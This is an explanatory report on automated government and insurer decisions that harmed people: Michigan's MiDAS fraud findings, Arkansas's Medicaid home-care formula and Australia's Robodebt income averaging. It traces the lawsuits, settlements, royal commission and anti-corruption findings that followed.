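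If an insurer had to pay for a proper review of every refusal, it would probably go back to paying most claims for $200 tests without examining them. Patients like van Terheyden would benefit, but premiums would also cover more useless tests. A cheaper alternative is to stop presenting these refusals as medical judgments. The insurer could tell the doctor that the codes do not match, invite her to correct them or explain, and send the claim to a physician only if she does. Cigna's letters already invite resubmission, but only after the claim has been refused under a physician's signature, and most patients never challenge the refusal.

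## Benefits cut and fraud found by software: Michigan and Arkansas

People who lose state benefits have no contract to rely on, unlike a patient who suspects that software refused her claim when her insurance policy promised a physician's review. They have to rely largely on the US Constitution, which forbids a government to take a person's property without due process of law. In practice, officials must tell them what they propose to do and why, and give them a chance to respond. Since the US Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments.

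In the 2010s Michigan automated fraud accusations against unemployed people, and Arkansas used software to decide how much help disabled people received at home. Courts ruled against both states, but most of the people harmed never received damages.

### How MiDAS treated silence as fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency pays people who have lost their jobs and recovers money from those who claim while they are earning. In 2011 it began to replace its computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $52 million (Bridge Michigan, 2024) and opened to claimants in October 2013. Much of what is known about how the agency built MiDAS comes from *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit against officials and contractors. The agency relied on a consulting firm, CSG Government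 Solutions, to draft the request for bids and manage the project. The request called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". A second firm, FAST Enterprises, adapted its commercial product, GenTax, to do this.

The process had five steps:

1. MiDAS flagged a claim as possible fraud, for example because an employer's wage report did not match it.
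2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire with a multiple-choice question and room for a statement. Some people received it by post at their last known address. Others got only a generic email telling them to check their online account.
3. If the claimant did not reply, or chose certain answers, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud.
4. It sent notices demanding repayment, with penalties and interest, and gave her 30 days to protest.
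5. After 30 days the finding became final. The state could then refuse her new benefits, take part of her wages or seize her tax refund. MiDAS started the tax seizures automatically.

A missing reply is poor evidence of intent to deceive. Many of the accused had stopped claiming benefits months or years earlier and had no reason to check their accounts. The questionnaire also did not make clear that the agency suspected fraud.

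The evidence behind the accusation could be wrong too. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency sometimes divided the total evenly among the weeks, a practice called income spreading. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,000, which the agency spreads over 13 weeks at about $460 a week. She then appears to have worked during the seven weeks for which she truthfully reported no earnings. Judge David Lawson described the practice as falsified evidence in the 2021 opinion.

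Answering the agency did not always help. Grant Bauserman collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of misleading it and billed him $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015 anyway. In September it finally read what he had sent, declared its findings "null and void" and returned his money.

The agency's arrangements created an accountability sink, in which few employees could have prevented this. The head of the unit that collected overpayments testified that she had no power to stop a collection. When people called her unit to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and dial another number, because agency policy did not allow transfers. Another unit prepared files so that the state could oppose claimants who tried to clear these debts in bankruptcy, but it had no procedure for checking whether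 the fraud finding was valid.

### What the state found when it checked

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. In 2016 the agency re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% figure is still associated with MiDAS, but it covers only this first batch. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), from the agency's parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, gives fuller results. The completed review covered every case from the period in which the agency had penalised someone for fraud and the person had not appealed.

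| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

In most of the reversed cases, the state said, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but they should not have faced fraud penalties.

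Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals. In the other 93%, the agency had treated the fraud finding as final because nobody appealed. By the state's own count, about 44,000 of those unappealed findings were wrong. An organisation that takes silence as agreement can therefore be wrong most of the time without noticing. Nobody has published comparable figures for UnitedHealth's or Cigna's refusals.

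The investigators' fraud findings were reversed about half as often as the computer's, although the agency may have sent them a different sort of case. Their reversal rate was still very high, at 44%. One reason is that the investigators often started from the same bad evidence, and their review did little good when they accepted it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a partial count published in May, reports that averaged quarterly wages featured in 72% of the reversals in cases that staff had handled.

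### Suing the state: Bauserman

The obvious defendant was the agency, but it is part of the state, and sovereign immunity protects a state from lawsuits it has not consented to. In federal court, this immunity bars almost any claim for damages against a state. A federal judge may still order state officials to stop breaking federal law, and one group of claimants sued for such an order. In January 2017 a judge approved an agreement under which Michigan stopped collecting the disputed debts until its staff had reviewed each case, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agreement also bound the agency to its August 2015 decision to stop letting the computer find fraud by itself.

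The question of damages remained. Bauserman and two others had sued the agency in the Michigan Court of Claims in 2015, alleging that it had violated the due-process guarantee in the state's constitution. The agency argued that they had sued too late and that they could have used the ordinary benefit appeals system.

In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months claimants had to sue ran from the day the state first took their property, not from the day it accused them of fraud. Bauserman and Teddy Broe had sued in time, but the third plaintiff had not. The rule also barred claims by anyone whose money the state had first taken before March 9, 2015.

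The Michigan Supreme Court decided the second point in July 2022, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. It held by four to three that people can recover damages from the state when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The majority reasoned that a right without a remedy is no right at all, and that benefit appeals were no remedy for having property seized without a hearing. It also held the state vicariously liable for its agents' wrongs, whether or not they were following official policy. In a separate opinion the court ruled that governmental immunity is no defence to such claims, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*.

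Justice David Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The objection is substantial, since taxpayers fund the damages and judges do not write budgets. The majority left legislators some control by letting them substitute their own remedy if it protects the right equally well. Michigan's legislature had not done so for people in Bauserman's position.

Michigan then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The MIRS report *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) describes how the money was divided. The agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. The cut-off date reduced that number to 8,205, of whom 3,206 filed claims, about 8% of the original estimate. Lawyers' fees took an estimated $6.6 million. Another $8.8 million was set aside for economic losses, about $2,700 per claimant,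 and 969 people who suffered hardships such as eviction or bankruptcy were due a further $4,131 on average.

Every successful claimant in the settlement received more than the state had seized from them. Others received only refunds. The agency had said in 2017 that it was returning $20.8 million after its review, which repaid the money seized but did not compensate people for the hardship the seizures caused.

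### Suing the officials: Cahoo

In 2017 Patti Jo Cahoo and four other claimants sued nineteen agency employees and three contractors in federal court. They sued under section 1983, a federal statute that allows lawsuits against any "person" who uses state authority to violate constitutional rights. A state is not a person under the statute, so the plaintiffs had to show what each individual had done.

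They also had to overcome qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. A right usually meets that standard only if earlier court decisions on similar facts had made clear that the conduct was illegal. The doctrine is meant to let officials do their jobs without guessing how judges will develop the law. It also favours officials who try something new, because no court will have ruled on it yet.

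At first the plaintiffs succeeded. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, refused the officials immunity when they moved to dismiss the case. The plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS ended people's benefits immediately, without a hearing. *Goldberg* had long forbidden that, and the use of a computer made no difference.

The evidence turned out to be less favourable. By 2021 the judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and Lawson dismissed three more officials who had not shaped the policy. Two remained:

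- **Sharon Moffet-Massey** had directed the agency since April 2014. The fraud notices carried her name under the heading "authorized by", yet she testified that she had known of no "issues" with MiDAS. She turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after her staff warned her that they were too frequent. When the US Department of Labor told her the next month that a computer may not make such findings, she disputed it.
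- **Stephen Geskey**, a lawyer, ran the group that set policy for the system. He testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". He also drafted the agency's letter defending automatic decisions.

Lawson wanted a jury to decide how far each official was responsible for the inadequate forms. The Sixth Circuit reversed him by two votes to one in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The state had accused the four remaining plaintiffs of fraud after their benefits ended and had taken their money months or years later, after sending notices and offering appeals. No earlier case had clearly held that sequence unlawful, so both officials were immune. Bauserman's claim had survived in state court because the harm came with the seizure, not the accusation, but much the same reasoning defeated Cahoo in federal court.

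Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote for the majority that it made no sense to let a program make findings about a person's intent, or to spread income. But he thought the result would have been the same if employees had done all the work. Judge Alice Batchelder responded in dissent that the injury occurred when MiDAS issued its finding, and that claimants who never saw the notices had no real chance to appeal. In her view, the two officials "appear to argue their incompetence as an excuse".

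Sutton was probably right that the plaintiffs had no close precedent. Yet the decision leaves people in their position with little recourse against officials. The court did not rule on whether the forms were unconstitutional, so the next official who uses similar forms can say that the law is still unsettled.

### Suing the contractors

Private companies did not have qualified immunity, so FAST and CSG needed other defences. FAST argued that MiDAS was not a "person". Lawson replied by quoting the appeals court's first opinion: "MiDAS did not create itself."

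Both firms also argued that the agency had made the decisions. A plaintiff must prove that the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm was close enough to justify liability. In that federal circuit, a defendant can be liable even if somebody else took the final step, as long as that step was foreseeable. Lawson found enough evidence for a jury against both companies, though the case against CSG was stronger. CSG had advised the agency to average people's earnings when neither they nor their employers gave better information, and the agency had done so. The agency ignored CSG's recommendation to use a clearer questionnaire. FAST had less influence over policy, but it had configured nearly all of the system and promised in its contract that the letter templates would comply with state and federal law.

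FAST finally argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson held that this defence covers people who rely on the law as it stands, such as a union collecting a fee that the Supreme Court allows at the time, but not a firm that relies on its customer. Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and a computer program could not be such a representative.

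The ruling helps future plaintiffs because it rejects the excuse that a vendor built only what its client ordered. But Lawson decided only that a jury could find the companies responsible. He declined to reconsider in January 2022, and the claims were still pending when the appeals court ruled in June 2023. MIRS reported in January 2024 that a "separate federal lawsuit" had recently settled but did not identify it. If it was *Cahoo*, no jury will decide what the contractors owed.

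Michigan meant to take its staff out of these decisions, because it asked bidders for a system that would do so. The motive was probably to save labour, and nothing in the court opinions suggests that officials wanted to avoid liability. Even so, the agency later came close to blaming the software. When the settlement became final, its director, Julia Dale, who had arrived long after MiDAS was introduced, said the case had "pointed out the limitations of our existing computer system", according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). A worse limitation than the system's age was that it decided cases when claimants did not reply, as the state had specified.

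### Arkansas's formula for home care

ARChoices is a programme within Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It pays for helpers who look after older and disabled people at home, if their needs are serious enough to qualify them for a nursing home. *ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the charity that represented many of these people, describes how the state set their hours of help. Until 2013 a nurse visited, asked about 30 questions and set the hours. From 2013 the nurse asked more than 280 questions but still set the hours. In January 2016 the state kept the same questions but began using a formula to set the hours. The formula sorted each person into one of 23 "resource utilization groups" according to diagnosis and answers, and the group determined the hours.

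An advantage of this kind of formula is consistency, since two nurses may give the same person different hours. But it can use only what the questions cover, and because it sorts about 8,000 people into 23 groups, it must treat many people in different circumstances alike. A nurse who saw that the result was too low could no longer raise it.

A lawyer for the plaintiffs wrote in Common Dreams (2025) that about 4,000 people faced cuts. He described people with quadriplegia or cerebral palsy who lost 20% to 50% of their care and were left lying in their own waste. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, had her care cut from 46 hours a week to 35. The same cut for all 4,000 people would total nearly 2.3 million hours a year.

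Officials could not explain how the formula had set a particular person's hours, which also made its mistakes hard to find. The lawsuits exposed some of them. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software company had installed a version that failed to account for diabetes, and that an error in the code for cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. The nurses who filled in the questionnaires could not see either fault.

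### What the Arkansas courts ordered

Jacobs won first, in October 2016, when federal judge D. Price Marshall held that the state's Department of Human Services had not given adequate notice of why her hours were falling and barred it from reducing them until it did, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). She died eleven days later. The court later awarded Legal Aid $83,787 for its fees and costs in her case, about half of what the charity had requested, according to Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

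Seven other people sued in state court in January 2017. They alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, but they challenged how the department had adopted it. State agencies must publish proposed rules for public comment, and the plaintiffs said the department's notice had not given enough detail about the formula. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from using the formula on the seven, and the Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld his order that November. In May 2018 he barred the department from using the formula at all until it had properly adopted rules for it, according to the Associated Press (2018).

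The two judges had found fault with a letter and a public notice. Neither ruled that 35 hours was too little for a woman with advanced dementia, or that a state may not use a formula. Procedural grounds spared the plaintiffs from having to prove how the software worked or how many hours would have been right, but they also let the state fix the procedure and keep using a formula. When the department issued an emergency rule, Griffen held it in contempt. In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed that finding in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), because his order had not expressly forbidden a new rule. By then the department had adopted a permanent replacement and Griffen had lifted his ban.

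Disputes continued under the assessment tool that followed. The department told Ginger Elder in March 2019 that she would lose her benefits, then restored about 30 hours of care a week in June 2020. Her lawyers pointed out that this did not make up for the care she had gone without, according to *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas. The officials she sued invoked the state's immunity. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the lawsuit continue in *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022). It noted that the state would reassess the plaintiffs every year and that, the plaintiffs alleged, it had no plans to change the tool.

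In 2023 three people in the programme settled a due-process lawsuit against department officials for $460,000, including legal costs, and the state agreed to improvements for all of the programme's roughly 11,000 members. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) calls the settlement historic, and it may be for the programme, but it paid only the three plaintiffs.

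### Stopping a system and paying its victims

A court order to stop a practice is easier to win than damages. It does not make the state pay for past harm, immunity does not block it, and one plaintiff can obtain a change that helps thousands. Damages require a defendant without immunity, a lawsuit filed in time, and proof of what each person lost. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings after 22 months, but the people it had accused waited until 2024 for compensation. A deployer that risks only an order to stop keeps whatever it saved before the order.

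Michigan's unemployment agency was in court again in 2025 over claims from the pandemic, when it was still running MiDAS. More than 23,000 people said it had demanded repayment before deciding whether they had appealed properly. The proposed settlement would pay them an average of just over $1,400, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025). The claimants could seek money because they sued the state in its own court, where *Bauserman* had established that damages were available.

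The more common result is a court order, as in Tennessee. Deloitte, a consulting firm, operates the software that decides who qualifies for Medicaid there, but the defendant in the case was the programme's director. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state's programme had broken the law, and wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits they are entitled to.

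In Michigan, a Deloitte-run system wrongly denied Medicaid to Marie Noon, a disabled former bank manager, in 2025. She lost months to the denial and nearly gave up (Pradhan, Liss and Wells 2026, *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*). In October 2026 Democratic senators urged the federal government to set stricter rules for the companies that build such systems (Liss and Pradhan 2026, *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems*). These rules would apply to contractors directly, even if no claimant had proved in court that they, rather than the state, had caused her loss.

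## Automated debts without a lawful basis: Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government also averaged people's income over time, on a much larger scale than Michigan. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, its Department of Human Services divided benefit recipients' yearly wages evenly among the year's fortnights, compared the result with the income they had declared, and billed them for supposed overpayments. The scheme was unlawful. Before it began, lawyers in another government department had advised that it might be.

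In 2022 a newly elected government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel people to give evidence, under the former judge Catherine Holmes. The commission heard 115 witnesses (The New Daily, 2023) and made 57 recommendations in its *Report* (2023). *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the law blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the report's overview. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) covers the report's findings on individual officials and ministers.

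### How averaging creates a debt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight, so that she gets help when she has no wages. But employers report wages to the tax office as a total for a period, which can be the whole financial year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. She declares all this truthfully. Her employer reports that it paid her A$26,000 that year. Averaging divides the total by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight.

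| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$26,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged earnings | A$13,000 | A$13,000 | A$26,000 |
| Error | A$13,000 too low | A$13,000 too high | None |

The system calculates that she failed to declare A$13,000. The two errors cancel over the year, but only one affects her, because she was not claiming benefit while she worked. Her debt would be less than A$13,000, since a benefit falls by only part of each dollar earned. If hers fell by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 a fortnight, she would owe A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435.

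If her employer had told the tax office that she worked only from July to December, the system would have averaged her wages over those months and found no debt. But employers often reported a full year of employment for people who had worked only part of it. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

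Averaging is accurate for someone on a steady wage. Officials had used it lawfully before, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income was regular. Human Services knew that averaging without such evidence usually produced a different debt from a manual calculation. When it compared the two methods in 2014, just over 95% of the debts were different. The figure does not show how large the differences were, but it should have ruled out treating an average as proof.

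### From officer to recipient

Human Services had long compared its records with the tax office's. Each year its officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. The department could demand money only after these steps.

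Robodebt removed the officer from most cases. The system sent the recipient the employer's figure and asked her to explain any discrepancy online. If she did not reply, or could not supply details that the department accepted, the system averaged the figure and raised a debt. A discrepancy had previously been a reason to investigate, but the department now treated it as proof of a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The department had legal powers to get pay records from employers, but it left that work to recipients, who had no such powers.

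With this change, the plan could cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many a year as officers had been reviewing. It depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters.

Many recipients had little chance of answering. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had since closed. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. Others logged on and confirmed their annual earnings because the figure was correct, with no warning that the system would then spread it over fortnights when they had not worked.

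In pilot studies in 2015, about 60% of people did not respond, so Human Services could expect most cases to end in averaging. By late January 2017, a few months after the online system began sending 20,000 notices a week, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the system. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated.

In 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, brought back a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. The debts were still unlawful because the department continued to use the average as its evidence when it had no better evidence.

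### Four years of losing quietly

Some recipients challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and in 2016 and 2017 several won because averaging could not show what they had earned. One ruling, on March 8, 2017, concluded that the method was unlawful. Human Services did not appeal. It followed the tribunal's order in each case but kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find out about them.

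Human Services' rules required it to refer rulings that raised important legal questions to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law. An appeal would have forced a higher tier of the tribunal to decide the question. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed appeals at Human Services, accepted before the Royal Commission that not appealing the March ruling amounted to admitting that it was right. Patients similarly alleged that UnitedHealth paid the few claimants whose cases came close to reaching a judge.

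Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, published an article in April 2018 attacking the legal basis of averaging. Social Services then asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft in August 2018, the firm advised that the method was not permissible. The department never had the firm finish the draft and did not act on it.

Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, the government's lawyers warned that the averaged figure could not establish a debt. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a ruling. It also agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, a senior government legal adviser, who confirmed in September that averaged data could not prove a debt without other evidence of a steady income. In November, the government settled the second case, *Amato*, accepted a court declaration to the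 same effect, and announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged data alone.

Nobody had needed to examine source code or call a statistician to show that the debts had no lawful basis. The method failed in the first case that the government could not end privately, but it took four years for a case to get that far.

### What the government repaid

Recipients began a class action in November 2019. Australia's federal government could not rely on the kind of immunity that protected Michigan, and in May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for unjust enrichment. A defendant who loses such a claim must return money it had no right to keep, so the recipients did not have to prove that any official had been careless or dishonest. The government announced refunds soon afterwards.

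| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds to about 381,000 people | A$746 million |
| Debts cancelled | A$1.751 billion |
| Compensation in the 2020 settlement | A$112 million |
| Further compensation agreed in 2025 | A$475 million |

The average refund was nearly A$2,000. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement issued with the report, Prime Minister Albanese put the number of victims at more than 500,000, presumably including some who had not yet repaid anything.

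The New Daily reported the 2020 settlement as worth A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. Only A$112 million was new money, or about A$290 for each person who received a refund, before legal costs. That was small compared with the harm some people described. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, told the news agency AAP that the government took A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017 although she had agreed to a payment plan (Canberra Daily, *Revealed*, 2026). She could not afford medical care for her daughter, who was ill.

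When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, he thought the evidence pointed more to a massive blunder than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered advice and emails that the claimants had lacked. Their lawyers took this evidence back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. The new sum was more than four times the old one, and the main thing that had changed was the evidence of what officials knew, although a settlement does not establish why a defendant paid.

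### How the legal warning disappeared

A Human Services minute of June 2014 first proposed the wider use of averaging. It said that legislation was no barrier and cited a provision that allows a form of averaging only in specified circumstances. The officials who developed the idea were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that it was unlawful.

Social Services heard about the proposal that October and consulted its lawyers, who advised that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". According to LSJ, a legal journal, there is no evidence that Social Services passed this advice on at the time. In January 2015, Social Services sent its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, the Human Services general manager responsible for the proposal, forwarded them to two colleagues with the instruction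 "DO NOT FORWARD". He then reworded the proposal so that it mentioned neither averaging nor the need for a new law.

Social Services objected again. The version that reached its minister, Scott Morrison, in February said legislation would be needed but did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason. Morrison signed it on February 20, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes to policy and law.

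By March 3, Human Services had a proposal for Cabinet stating that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and assured ministers that the department would not change how it assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on March 25.

The department's figures are inconsistent with the account that averaging had been dropped. The department still planned 866,857 reviews, and its estimate of gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Without averaging, officers would have had to investigate those cases, and the savings would have shrunk. The Royal Commission therefore thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed averaging had gone. Asking parliament for a new law would have meant changing the basis on which people had received their benefits years earlier.

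### What the overseers and consultants learned

By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, had opened an inquiry. Social Services again consulted a lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice. She now wrote that the government could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no statute or court decision. The Royal Commission found that pressure from a colleague had influenced her.

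Social Services first sent the Ombudsman only the 2017 advice. The Royal Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, had decided to hold back the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman then obtained the paper Morrison had signed and asked about the legislation it mentioned. The department handed over the 2014 advice and said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the figures, although the plan had always included this.

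The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's business rules accurately reflected the law. He had given substantial weight to a letter in which Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services, said without having checked that the scheme complied. For the next two years both departments answered critics by citing the Ombudsman, whose conclusion rested partly on their own assurance, and nobody had to defend averaging on its merits. This arrangement is an accountability sink in Davies's sense, although the officials who supplied the false information were identifiable.

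Human Services also hired the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in early 2017, and by June PwC had almost finished a report on the scheme's deficiencies. The department paid the full fee but never received the report. The Royal Commission inferred that Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of Human Services, had stopped it because its criticisms would be damaging. When investigators later asked PwC for records of any such instruction, none of the eight documents it produced contained one. The consultants' knowledge did not help recipients, because the client could decide whether there would be a report.

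In 2018 Campbell's successor, Renée Leon, asked the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, whether the scheme was lawful. According to Leon, Musolino said that officials may rely on the best available evidence. The Royal Commission responded that the best available evidence may still be incapable of supporting the decision.

### Who intended it and who did not ask

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that investigates officials and politicians. That body's inquiry was narrower than the Royal Commission's, examining whether each person's conduct on particular occasions was corrupt. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), it agreed with the Royal Commission about only two of the six.

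| Person and post at the time | Royal Commission (2023) | Anti-corruption commission (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Set out to mislead Cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
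| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly failed to give proper legal advice | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knew that the proposal would mislead Cabinet and stayed silent | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Let Cabinet be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

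Campbell, the head of the department, accepted that the Cabinet proposal was likely to mislead but called her failure to correct it an oversight. The Royal Commission thought such an oversight would have been extraordinary for someone of her experience. The anti-corruption investigators heard 39 witnesses in private, including all six people who had been referred, and required clear proof because the allegation was so serious. Their conclusion that she was not corrupt deserves weight, but it does not make the proposal accurate or explain why she let it through.

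Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had described averaging as an established practice, but the Commission rejected his evidence as untrue. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), he said that the later inquiry had supported his account of a longstanding practice. He also maintained, AAP reported, that he had relied on departmental advice that was wrong. Both points have some merit, since the department had used averaging before and officials did write the misleading proposal. But Morrison had signed a paper saying that new legislation was needed, and a few weeks later he took a proposal to Cabinet saying that it was not. His failure to ask why is evidence of carelessness, though the investigators did not find it corrupt.

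Several other people come closer to indifference than to intent:

- **Christian Porter**, who followed Morrison at Social Services, knew that the scheme used averaging but did not ask for the legal advice on it. The Royal Commission found that he could not rationally have been satisfied that it was lawful.
- **Alan Tudge** improved the website and the letters but did not examine the averaging. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor. He did not order a comprehensive review. He also used recipients' information in the media to counter criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.
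- **Serena Wilson**, before her dealings with the Ombudsman, did not know in 2015 that averaging would go ahead. The Royal Commission thought that she had avoided asking too closely because the minister wanted the scheme.

The Royal Commission found that Stuart Robert, the minister when the scheme ended, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. Robert replied that he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme, according to the Goulburn Post. The Commission accepted only part of this and credited Leon with taking the first steps to end the scheme.

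Marise Payne, the minister for human services in 2015, was the exception, because the Royal Commission found that she was entitled to believe the Cabinet proposal.

### What happened to the people responsible

The anti-corruption commission announced in 2024 that it would not investigate any of the six people referred to it, and hundreds of complaints followed. The inspector who oversees the commission found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a retired High Court judge, then reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that all six justified an investigation. The commission began the investigation in April 2025 and reported in March 2026.

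Even then, the National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It said that key admissions from the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial and that the remaining evidence was too weak. Witnesses must answer the commission's questions, and in return the law limits how their answers can be used against them. The questioning therefore helped establish what the two officials had done but produced little evidence for prosecuting them. Both had already retired (The Point, 2026). The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, told parliament that all investigations arising from the Royal Commission had ended, according to Canberra Daily.

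The public service's own disciplinary inquiry found in September 2024 that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell and Leon, had breached the service's code of conduct. Penalties for those still employed included fines and demotions. Campbell had resigned from a later defence post in July 2023, and Leon had also left, so neither could be punished. The Royal Commission had recommended a law allowing a formal disciplinary declaration against former officials and agency heads.

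Recipients recovered their money from the government without proving anyone's state of mind, but to punish an individual official, investigators had to show what that person knew on a particular day, usually about a document several people had edited.

### Arithmetic that anyone could check

Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap depends on machines whose makers cannot predict what they will do. Robodebt's software did not learn from data, and its designers could have predicted every debt with a pocket calculator. The software's central error was visible in a single division, and the Royal Commission, discussing Porter, said it "did not take a genius" to see it.

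Yet the recipients faced much the same difficulties as people challenging an opaque model. They did not know how the department had calculated the debt, they had to disprove it with records they no longer had, and the officials they telephoned sent them back to the website. These difficulties came from unexplained letters, unpublished rulings, advice left in draft and a division of work between two departments. A simple program can be just as hard to challenge as an opaque model if the deployer hides how it works and requires the people it affects to prove it wrong.

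Transparency about the program would not have been enough either. The Ombudsman had looked at the business rules and approved them, but he lacked an honest account of the legal advice and was unwilling to decide the legal question himself.

The government conceded *Amato* because an annual average plainly cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. If a machine-learning model had scored each recipient's probability of having been overpaid, the government could have argued that the score was evidence, and the claimants would have needed experts and access to the model to answer. So although Robodebt is good evidence that unaccountable decisions do not require complex software, a more complex system might have been harder to defeat in court.

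Robodebt also shows the danger of writing rules only for artificial intelligence, because a law limited to systems that learn would not have applied to it or to Cigna's code matching.

### Rules for the next scheme

The Royal Commission recommended a single legal framework for automated decisions in government. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language when and how they automate decisions, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems for fairness, bias and ease of use.

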